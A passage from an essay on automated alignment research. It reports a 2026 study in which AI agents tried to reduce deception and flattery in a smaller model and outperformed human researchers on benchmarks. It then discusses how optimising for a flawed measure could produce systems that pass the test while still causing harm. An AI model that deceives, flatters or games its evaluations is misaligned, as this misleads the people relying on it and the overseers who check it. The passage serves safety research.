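A recent experiment also gives some reason for doubt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems in a smaller model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used benchmark scores to improve it. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods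 beat the human ones, and starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

That counts against seeding AI with human ideas when a benchmark already defines success. It is much weaker evidence about Nesov's examples, because working on a measurable problem for eight hours is very different from spending years working out what the problem is. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) itself describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

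In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate experiments well before conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. As experiments become easier to run, good measures become more valuable because AI researchers can make much more use of them.

The faster AI can adapt probes and other tools to a new architecture, the less reason early entrants have to do that work in advance. Choosing what to measure will probably depend on human judgement for longer. That strengthens the case for testing now what a JEPA's encoder represents, because automated researchers could later run thousands of experiments to improve the score on that test. But Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising for even the best available measures could produce worse results than following a sound training process that nobody can yet measure well. If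 the test is the wrong one, automated researchers would get very good at building systems that pass it, but the hospital cart might still pull out the oxygen tube.
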